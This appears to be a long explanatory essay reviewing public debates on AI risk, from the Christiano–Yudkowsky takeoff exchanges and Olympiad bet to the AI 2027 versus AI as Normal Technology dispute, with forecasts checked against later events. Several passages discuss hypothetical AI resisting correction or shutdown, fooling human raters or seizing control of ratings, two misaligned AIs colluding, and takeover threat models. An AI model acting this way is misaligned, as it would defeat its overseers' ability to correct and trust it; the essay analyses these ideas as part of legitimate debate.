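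He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which a tiny improvement can make an enormous difference to the reaction. If each neutron produces *k* new ones on average, the number of neutrons is multiplied by *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. Over ten thousand generations, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold if *k* is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001.

Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make every version of their AI useful, so AI's usefulness should increase much more smoothly. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If one system could improve itself from ordinary to overwhelmingly powerful in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month and would have reached that level first.

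His "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. He described a point at which AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, after which the speed doubles again in six months, then in another three, and so on. Those intervals add up to a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months). The two men disagreed more about how much the world would change before this final acceleration than about how fast it would be.

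Yudkowsky's best counterargument was that even if companies invested trillions of dollars in AI, the dangerous system could come from a neglected part of the field. His examples were the Wright brothers' plane and the first atomic pile, odd prototypes on which people had spent very little compared with all research on transport or weapons. Christiano accepted that sudden jumps happen in neglected areas, and thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was one, because a large laboratory had entered a field of small teams. He bet that by the time AI was close to transforming the world, nobody would be neglecting the relevant research.

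Christiano and Yudkowsky tested this on a case in November. A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari games with perhaps a quarter of the practice that earlier programs needed. In their last conversation of the series, Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". Christiano did not find another fourfold gain shocking, because he thought that previous yearly gains had been about fourfold and twofold and that few people had been working on the problem. He gave such jumps a probability of about 10 percent. He argued that Yudkowsky could gain from one only by giving them a higher probability in advance and accepting a loss each time progress was boring.

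Yudkowsky mostly declined to make near-term predictions because he thinks the near future is hard to predict. He also expected regulation to stop useful AI from affecting the economy much. He thought a company on the verge of ending the world might be able to build a true self-driving car but still be waiting for permission to sell it. This ruled out the obvious tests of their disagreement, since Christiano measured a technology's importance mainly by the money it made. Christiano objected that people can't claim events have vindicated their view if they made no predictions beforehand.

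Some of Christiano's predictions were poor. He guessed that OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, would earn less than $10 million a year at first and that this would double annually, reaching at most about $320 million after five doublings. Coding tools would exceed that if they brought in even 1 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue in July 2026. He also expected the chip designer Nvidia to do worse than other companies exposed to AI, but it did far better than most. Yudkowsky made no competing forecast in either case. He said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

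On the larger question, events since 2021 have favoured Christiano in one important respect. AI has become a huge business through steadily better language models, and METR's evidence suggests that it was already speeding up research at Anthropic in 2026. Yudkowsky had doubted that simply enlarging such models would lead to AGI. But the economy is not growing nearly fast enough to double in four years, and nobody can yet rule out a final jump from an unexpected direction.

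### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that they could settle within a few years. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at it. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent. Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

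Christiano worked out beforehand how much credit each of them should get for either result. A gold medal would be twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure as on Christiano's, so it would be one "bit" of evidence (log₂ of 2) for Yudkowsky. Without a gold medal, the evidence would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two equally would give Yudkowsky two-thirds of their trust after a gold, and Christiano 52 percent without one. Christiano added that it would be reasonable to update less, because neither of them had thought about the question for long.

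In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results on the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI said its experimental language model had two sessions of four and a half hours, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). OpenAI also said it had used general-purpose techniques, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* singles out as the most impressive part.

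There had been some confusion about whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. Christiano said in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he preferred the earlier one. He confirmed the outcome, and the market paid out to those who had bet on gold.

Yudkowsky therefore won, although he had put the odds at about five to one against a gold medal. His forecast was better than those of both groups in the 2022 tournament, but it was not especially bold. One commenter on Christiano's post believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 percent.

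Christiano had also written that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40 percent, and his probability of a hard (very sudden) takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50 percent. He said he would raise them by less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problem. Both companies' systems won gold this way, solving five of the six problems and failing on the last.

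A gold medal could not settle the main dispute, and Christiano had said so in advance. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a jump there was compatible with his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields. The result is also not evidence about whether AI systems will have dangerous goals. Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, so that Yudkowsky would also be taking a risk. They found no clean example that would resolve before what Christiano called "the end of days".

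Yudkowsky replied that he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and $10 trillion spent on training one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but the bet was awkward to write because Yudkowsky could win only when the world was too close to ending for four more years of ordinary progress. He would then have little time to use his winnings.

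### Ngo on how hard alignment is

Yudkowsky argued with Ngo about what kind of AI could save the world. He thought the first company to build AGI would have between three months and two years before others could build one that destroyed everything. In that time, the company would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop them. His example, which he said was not his real plan, was to release tiny self-copying machines that would melt the specialised chips used for AI.

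An AI able to do this must search through many possible plans and choose those that lead to a particular result. Yudkowsky calls this "consequentialism" and thinks it is dangerous by default. To explain why, Soares compared a plan that works in a wide range of conditions to a laser that refocuses itself when it meets fog or mirrors. Humans trying to switch the AI off would be another obstacle for the plan to get around. Developers would need a system that gets around every obstacle except those people deliberately put in its way.

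Ngo thought an AI could become intelligent without becoming goal-seeking. He argued that people want power partly because of how they evolved, and that an AI trained to answer questions or prove theorems would not share that history. It might understand science better than any human without having goals in the world. He suggested training an AI on experiments that last hours or days. If nothing in its training rewarded longer plans, it might lose track of what it was doing after a week. It could help with alignment research before anyone built something more dangerous.

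Yudkowsky replied that the same skills underlie many different tasks, so developers could not build an AI that was excellent at driving red cars but could not drive blue ones at all. He agreed that proving theorems might be fairly safe, and said he would switch to that research at once if a theorem alone could save the world. But he thought useful alignment research would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, which he considered among the most dangerous subjects for an AI to think about. He compared an AI that was weak enough to be safe but could still do a world-saving task to "nonwet water", a contradiction in terms.

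Since then, AI has made dramatic progress in mathematics without trying to take over the world, as Ngo thought it could, though Yudkowsky had said that his theory did not rule this out. Ngo also imagined that AI could be safer because it had a short attention span, nobody having trained it to work for longer. But companies want agents that can finish long projects, and the length of task these agents can complete has grown quickly. Ngo may still be right that developers could build AI with this limit, but that is little reassurance if they choose not to.

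In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, the second conversation, Ngo questioned whether "consequentialism" was a clear enough idea to predict anything, and asked for predictions that the theory had got right in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, and compared it to demanding that calculus produce something valuable before Newton could use it to describe the planets. Ngo answered that the use of calculus in mechanics is precisely defined, but that he could not tell whether Yudkowsky's idea was a precise concept or just a suggestive metaphor.

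Ngo began his written case, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, by observing that AI had beaten challenges such as chess with far less generality than people had expected. Neither he nor Yudkowsky gave way on that issue. In a closing note, Ngo said that the debate had moved him "about 15% of the way towards Eliezer's position". Most of that shift came from Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate, rather than from his theory of intelligence. Ngo gave no probabilities for his views before and after the debate. He recommended that people stop debating Yudkowsky's worldview for a while and try to derive its conclusions themselves, because further debate would probably run into the same differences about abstract ideas.

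### Shah on why an AI would have the wrong goals

Shah agreed with more of Yudkowsky's argument than Ngo did. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, he accepted that an AI able to change the world would need to plan in the dangerous way, and that companies would build one. He was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky because he thought that imperfect safety methods might work up to the level of intelligence people needed, that training might produce good enough goals without much special effort, and that people would probably coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest systems.

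Yudkowsky suspected that optimists stay optimistic by being vague about what a helpful AI would do. He thought they pictured it designing advanced machinery when they judged its usefulness, but giving hints to a mathematician when they judged its safety. He asked Shah to say exactly what a safe AI would do to help with alignment.

Shah offered three examples. An AI could label the parts of another neural network with names that people understand, rewrite the network as readable computer code, or search for inputs that make it behave badly. Yudkowsky thought the first two would only provide better evidence that a system was planning to kill everyone, not a way to stop it from planning that. Shah pointed out that the third was different, because developers could retrain the system on the inputs that made it behave badly. He also made the same complaint about stories of catastrophe, which he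 said were detailed about how a superintelligence would kill people but vague about why it would want to.

So they worked through a case in which developers train an AI on tasks where it is too weak to do harm and people can judge its answers. Later it becomes powerful and faces situations unlike anything in training. Yudkowsky said, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail." An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down even when they have built it slightly wrong. He argued that every task rewards good planning, while no simple principle common to the tasks rewards deference to humans. Shah saw no great reason to expect either success or failure.

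A long misunderstanding followed, because Shah had been using "corrigibility" partly to mean that an AI tries to find out what people want, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Such an AI starts out unsure of human preferences and learns about them by watching and asking. Yudkowsky and Soares said that this did not make it corrigible, since once it was confident it would stop accepting corrections, even if its conclusion was wrong. They all eventually agreed that an AI could consistently have the goal of learning what is good, and that nobody knew how to give it that goal reliably. Soares asked Shah to describe the remaining difficulties as MIRI saw them and called Shah's description "passable", a rare case in these logs of one side stating the other's view to its satisfaction.

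Shah's strongest objection was to the structure of the argument. He said that whenever he asked why an AI would have bad goals, Yudkowsky explained how much damage a very capable AI with bad goals could do, which Shah already accepted. Shah could list reasons to expect bad goals himself, but each seemed to him to show only that alignment could fail, and he did not see how they added up to near-certainty that it would. At his least charitable, he suspected a "Murphy bias", in which people assume the worst unless they have a proof of safety.

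Yudkowsky defended his pessimism by comparing AI to rockets. Rockets put so much strain on their materials that an engineering mistake usually makes a rocket explode and hardly ever makes it work better than planned. He argued that beginners in a hard field are too optimistic until they fail, but that with superintelligence the first failure would kill them. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as their ideas failed. They did not bet, because the failure Yudkowsky had in mind would leave nobody alive to collect the winnings.

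Yudkowsky later answered the question about goals, giving two reasons. The first was MIRI's usual analogy with human evolution. The second was that human judgements contain systematic errors. He argued that an AI that learned exactly what makes people give high ratings would learn that it could also earn them by fooling people or seizing control of the ratings, so even perfect success at learning from feedback would be fatal.

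That is a serious objection to relying on human ratings alone. Shah had already suggested having other AI systems help people judge the answers, for instance by making two copies of a model debate each other. Yudkowsky doubted that systems trained purely on text would learn to do new science before a more dangerous design overtook them. The Olympiad result counts somewhat against him, since a language model reached gold by reasoning in text. But companies had added a lot of reinforcement learning by then, and he had said that even small design changes might alter his prediction. The published conversation ends with Yudkowsky's answer, so it contains no reply from Shah about errors in human judgement.

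### Later rounds in 2022

In March 2022, MIRI opened a public thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, to discuss the whole series. Christiano said there that he usually thinks in terms of many possible futures and gives probabilities, while Yudkowsky looks for strong regularities that should hold in all of them. Christiano was sceptical of that approach and thought Yudkowsky was overselling it, but he attributed even more of the trouble to their different communication styles.

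Shah spent much of the thread on Yudkowsky's claim that any consistent story about how an AI works inside will be less hopeful than one that freely combines attractive features. Matthew Gray, another participant, defended the claim by arguing that people who treat features as independent can imagine a solution that combines two incompatible ones. Shah replied that the error can go either way. Someone who treated "even" and "odd" as independent would think that a quarter of whole numbers are both, when none are, but someone who treated "even" and "divisible by four" as independent would think that an eighth are both, when a quarter are. Gray answered that the mistake does favour optimism when people are searching for a solution, because they will pick out the combinations that only seem possible. Shah said that he was not reasoning that way.

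Yudkowsky also talked with the blogger Scott Alexander in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, which returns to the question of how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. Then in June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. Christiano answered within weeks with his own list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

The two sides agreed on much. Christiano thought there was a good chance that AI would deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, that there might be no agreed warning beforehand, and that the world might respond badly even if there was one. He also thought that much of the research done in the name of alignment avoided the central difficulties.

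Christiano's first disagreement was about learning from experience. He wrote that Yudkowsky switches between the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try and the claim that nothing before that try can teach them much. Christiano accepted the first and rejected the second. He also expected AI to become useful for alignment research well before it could take over, and he disliked the idea of a pivotal act, which he thought distracted from less drastic ways for AI to reduce the risk. Shah had made nearly the same point about learning in November, when he suggested that the two senses of the "first try" might explain most of Yudkowsky's confidence. Yudkowsky had replied that early failures do teach people something, but mostly that the problem is harder than they hoped. His example was the founders of AI, who learned that from their failure in the 1950s but did not learn how to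 build AGI.

### Replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book for the general public, so it drew replies from many more people than the logs had. William MacAskill of Forethought, who puts the risk of AI takeover at between 1 and 40 percent, found its arguments disappointing. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares relied too much on the analogy with evolution and were too quick to conclude that an imperfectly aligned AI would want to seize power. An AI with slightly wrong goals might still prefer a safe deal with humans to a risky rebellion.

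Rob Bensinger of MIRI published a reply to MacAskill, arguing that the book's case doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability and that small successes with weak systems offer little reassurance about much stronger ones. The exchange meets the test of two groups answering each other's stated arguments. But MacAskill's range is so wide that people at its top and bottom would disagree about almost every policy, and Bensinger's reply gave him no particular reason to move within it.

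Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, objected that the book assumes AI will improve explosively without properly defending that assumption. She argued that humanity has only one chance to get alignment right if AI improves this way. Max Harms of MIRI replied that humanity would have only one chance no matter how slowly AI improved.

MIRI had already taken this position in 2021, when Yudkowsky told Christiano several times that everyone would still die even if the economy doubled first. Collier's objection still affects the size of the risk, because slower progress would leave more time to study systems nearly as capable as the dangerous ones. A reader who rejects a sudden takeoff can accept Harms's reply in full and still reasonably estimate a much lower risk than MIRI does.

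Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was friendlier to the book. He enjoyed most of it and agreed that misaligned AI could well take over, but he was not persuaded that it almost certainly would. He is more hopeful than MIRI about the kind of control research Redwood does, and he estimates a 35 percent chance of takeover within ten years, far below Yudkowsky's figures.

The most hostile of these replies came from Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize. Their company sells training environments to AI developers and aims to automate as much work as possible, so the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would probably destroy their business. They argued that the book offers analogies instead of evidence and that its theory fits any behaviour an AI might show before the predicted catastrophe.

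Their financial interest is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but the complaint does not depend on it. Christiano, who had no product to sell, had said much the same in 2021 when he asked Yudkowsky for predictions, and so had Ngo. Readers defended MIRI's view against the Mechanize essay online, but they wrote as individuals, so their replies were not a debate between the two organisations.

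### Did anyone change their estimate?

Ngo's shift of 15 percent is the clearest change that anyone in these debates attributed to an opponent's arguments. Shah came to understand MIRI's position better, but his opinion of it stayed about the same. Yudkowsky once noted "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view over his own, but he admitted a larger error in the debate with Hanson, which was that he had not been extreme enough. In 2021, Soares's quick estimates for Carlsmith's argument came to about 70 percent. Four years later, he and Yudkowsky titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which sounds more certain but is not a probability estimate.

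Christiano has changed his views more, at least about timing. In early 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2040. By November 2026, according to Dwarkesh Patel, he gave superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down. His estimate of the probability of AI takeover rose from 22 percent in April 2023 to 50 percent in November 2026, but the later figure applies only to an unrestrained race, which could explain some or all of the increase.

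The speed of AI progress is more likely to have caused the change than anything Yudkowsky told Christiano. But if the outcome to which Christiano gives a one in three chance happens, world output will hardly have time to double over four years first, and Yudkowsky will have been right about the test Christiano proposed in 2018.

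## What have the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology settled between them?

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected powerful AI to transform the world, but argued about how suddenly it would do so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the change to take decades, however fast the technology improves. Their main opponents wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, which predicts that AI will transform the world soon after it learns to do AI research.

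AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology came out two weeks apart in April 2025, by coincidence. The two teams have since debated in public, criticised each other in writing and signed a joint article, which easily counts as a direct published exchange.

### What sets the pace?

In *AI 2027*, the decisive events happen inside an AI company. AI takes over the company's programming and then its research, each generation of AI helps to build a better one, and the company goes from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year. Most of the economy could ignore AI during this time, as long as the AI companies, the government and the armed forces used it heavily. A company with superintelligence can use it to get past other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

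In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI affects the world only when people use it, and that this takes several stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better method does not remove the limits on later stages.

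Self-driving cars are one of their examples. As the cars drove better, companies could test them in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which improved the driving further. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess through a similar loop, by playing against itself, in a few hours. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of tests.

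Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is "normal" in the way electricity is, so they still expect profound effects. They describe a future in which people and organisations stay in control of AI, and controlling it makes up a growing share of people's work. They call this their median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, consistent with their objection to putting probabilities on AI catastrophe.

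### Six objections and the replies

The AI 2027 team replied in the summer of 2025 with the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, beginning with the claim that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the reply to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because of safety concerns. Alexander replied that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most cautious institutions. Doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots without waiting for their hospitals or firms to approve them, and one study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

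Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, with a guide to their views. They argued that having access to AI is different from using it for important work. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day.

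So the two teams disagreed even about the present. The figures for doctors can't settle whether *AI 2027* is realistic, because AI companies could automate their own research even if doctors ignored AI completely. Slow adoption in hospitals is good evidence about when AI will change medicine, but it tells us little about how soon a company could build superintelligence.

Alexander next questioned the speed limits. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he thought self-driving cars had taken decades because AI needed far more data than people do, and that this could change. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles doubted the comparison, because beginners already seem to know most of the movements. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for speed limits is stronger where knowledge comes from experiments on people, as in drug trials, because even an AI that learned from very little data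 would have to wait for a five-year trial to end.

Alexander thought the key disagreement was about recursive self-improvement, and he was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had written so little about it. They expected AI to take a gradually larger part in AI research. He agreed that there would be no sudden jump, but pointed out that exponential growth is gradual too. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they had said little because they don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They argued that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

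Narayanan and Kapoor also think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Alexander compared this to denying that a jumbo jet is larger than a person because size is hard to define. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander saw no reason why evolution should have brought humans to the limit of either skill. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never tied human ability to biology, since people become more capable through their tools, including AI. Their reply is fair, but it makes the predictions harder to test, because the result will depend on how much AI the human team is allowed to use.

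On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor believe that companies can control AI without first solving alignment, by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. Alexander accepted this for AI of roughly human ability but not for AI far more capable than that. He compared this to espionage, where an agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about disloyal staff. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for defence against the other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. Neither side is likely to change its view on control while they disagree about how capable AI can become.

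Narayanan and Kapoor had also called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compared it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the matter. They put nuclear war in a different category. Alexander rejected the distinction because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. He also recalled that in early March 2020 some people dismissed a global COVID pandemic as too speculative to prepare for, though he acknowledged that other scares had come to nothing. The COVID example shows that uncertainty is no reason to assume safety, but it doesn't show how likely an AI catastrophe is.

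Alexander's last complaint was that Narayanan and Kapoor gave no dates. He guessed from their historical analogies that they thought transformative AI was 50 to 100 years away, and argued that even on that timeline people should start preparing now, as earlier generations should have done for climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that dated scenarios make sense only within their opponents' worldview. When the AI 2027 team asks what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor say it will be much like 2025.

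Narayanan and Kapoor felt that most of Alexander's reply talked past them, so they did not answer it point by point. They preferred moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten within a year, including debates with Kokotajlo and Lifland. In one of these, Kokotajlo conceded that his 2021 predictions for the years up to 2026 had mostly been wrong about AI's effects on society, although Narayanan and Kapoor found them "eerily accurate" about the technology. That difference fits their view that social effects don't follow predictably from capabilities, though it is only one forecaster's record.

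### The workshop and the joint article

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a two-day workshop to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then brought the two teams together and wrote the first draft of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen represented *AI 2027*.

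The article lists eleven points of agreement. Several depend on the term "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

| | What both teams accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists | The AI 2027 authors think it may stop being normal somewhat earlier |
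| 2 | Strong AGI would not be normal if people built and used it within the next decade | Whether anyone will build it that soon |
| 3 | AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much benchmark scores show about real work |
| 4 | AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not exist before then | Whether AI will become reliable within about ten years or much later |
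| 5 | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| 6 | Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other controls would be enough for very advanced AI |
| 7 | Current AI must not control critical systems | Whether future AI could be safe enough to do so |
| 8 | AI companies should be transparent and accept audits | None stated |
| 9 | Governments need more technical expertise | None stated |
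| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| 11 | Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether rapid self-improvement is likely |

On the second point, Narayanan and Kapoor said that if people build and use strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think nobody can create strong AGI in a laboratory by enlarging language models. They think it would have to learn through long contact with the real world, which would limit the pace. The AI 2027 authors, whose median dates lay between 2030 and 2035, thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

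Narayanan and Kapoor also came closer to giving the date Alexander had wanted. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The two teams agree more about safety than their earlier exchange suggested. Both think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly. They can support the same precautions for now, even though AI as Normal Technology expects controls to keep working and AI 2027 expects them to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

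### The forecasts one year later

The joint article says it is "possible" that AI will master all the benchmarks it covers by 2027 or 2028, including general-knowledge tests such as MMLU, programming tests such as SWE-Bench, and even the ARC-AGI puzzles. This looks likely to come true, and the rapid rise in scores on FrontierMath, which the article does not name, points the same way. But the forecast was a weak one, since it claimed only that this was possible. The two sides also disagree about what high scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think top marks on SWE-Bench would show that AI can replace software engineers, while AI 2027 treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close automated AI research is.

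They made a bolder forecast about science, that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. Less than a year after they wrote this, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents had worked together for 88 hours to find it.

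In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked out the proof with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he could not yet fully explain.

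That was a collaboration, so it doesn't clearly contradict the forecast. The Navier–Stokes solution comes closer to contradicting it, although people still chose the problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the problem only after hearing about his work, according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort at OpenAI, called Buckmaster's allegations false.

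AI 2027 could answer that the shared forecast was too cautious by more than two years. If AI can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and needs people mainly to choose the problem, it may soon be able to do much of AI research too.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that mathematics is unusually suited to AI because software can check every step of a proof. Most sciences have no equivalent check, and their experiments take time. They could add that a solution has little effect until people can use it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said OpenAI's 166-page proof had taught them very little, though one thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* calls the problem "important but useless".

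If mathematics counts as science, the forecast has probably failed already. The authors defined neither "independently" nor "new science", so Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably defend a narrower version about sciences that need experiments. Their guide had already told readers that a new breakthrough should not make them more sceptical of the theory, because it predicts slow effects rather than slow technical progress. That is consistent, but it means even the most impressive proof would be little evidence against the theory.

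### Can AI do open-ended research?

Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence from a test on AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and more for computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

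They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like the human researchers' own. But they dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and left more than half of their credit unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, but responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats and never got an acceptance in dozens of rounds. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

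Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written both. Kapoor and Narayanan are also known for arguing one side of this debate, and they acknowledge that this may have biased them. They recruited collaborators with other views and released the reviews so that others could judge the results.

Each team can cite METR's investigation of Anthropic as evidence. The joint article predicted that when AI automates part of AI research, overall progress will speed up, but not dramatically, because something else will hold it back. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the pace of progress on the company's models had only about doubled. Even if staff greatly overestimated their productivity, this is roughly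 the pattern both teams predicted.

But METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck ahead. It also studied unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, which may be better at research than the ones that failed the open-ended test. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

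How much those remaining contributions matter depends on simple arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose AI makes its share of research work a hundred times as fast. If that share is half, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If it is 80 percent, research goes about five times as fast, and if it is 99 percent, about 50 times. AI could take over most of the work with only moderate effects on the pace, then speed research up greatly by learning to do the rest. AI 2027 predicts that it will learn this soon. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, and think that shortages of computing power or real-world data might slow progress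 even if it did.

### Two essays on the same day

The METR report led the AI 2027 authors to abandon part of the common ground. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a forecast of a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert AI before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. Someone near the top of that range can no longer agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, a claim the AI 2027 authors had "only barely" accepted. The pace of progress also surprised them, since the chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November was less than 4 percent even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive. They called for an urgent pause or a substantial slowdown.

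That same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Rishi Bommasani is an AI researcher at Stanford University. The three sort responses to AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. They think many AI company leaders take only the potential seriously, expecting superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and that some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption. They think others see the obstacles clearly but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from change.

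Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes seriously both rapid AI progress and the limits on how quickly it has effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. They would ask how regulators could speed up trials without losing what makes them useful. On safety, they favour many kinds of defence, including alignment, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

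The chart is a little unfair if it is meant to include the AI 2027 authors among the critics who ignore obstacles. The AI Futures Project has modelled limits on computing power and training time, and argues that AI will overcome them. But the essay shows a change of emphasis. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said they hardly discussed self-improvement because it was not central to their view. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on STABL's research agenda. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended tasks.

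Both teams also agreed that information about AI capabilities should flow quickly from companies to the public, especially if AI was speeding up its own development, but this has been hard to put into practice. Anthropic let METR assess how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish said that publishing it would help other companies speed up too. That is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one, but removing the evidence leaves both teams arguing about something neither can check.

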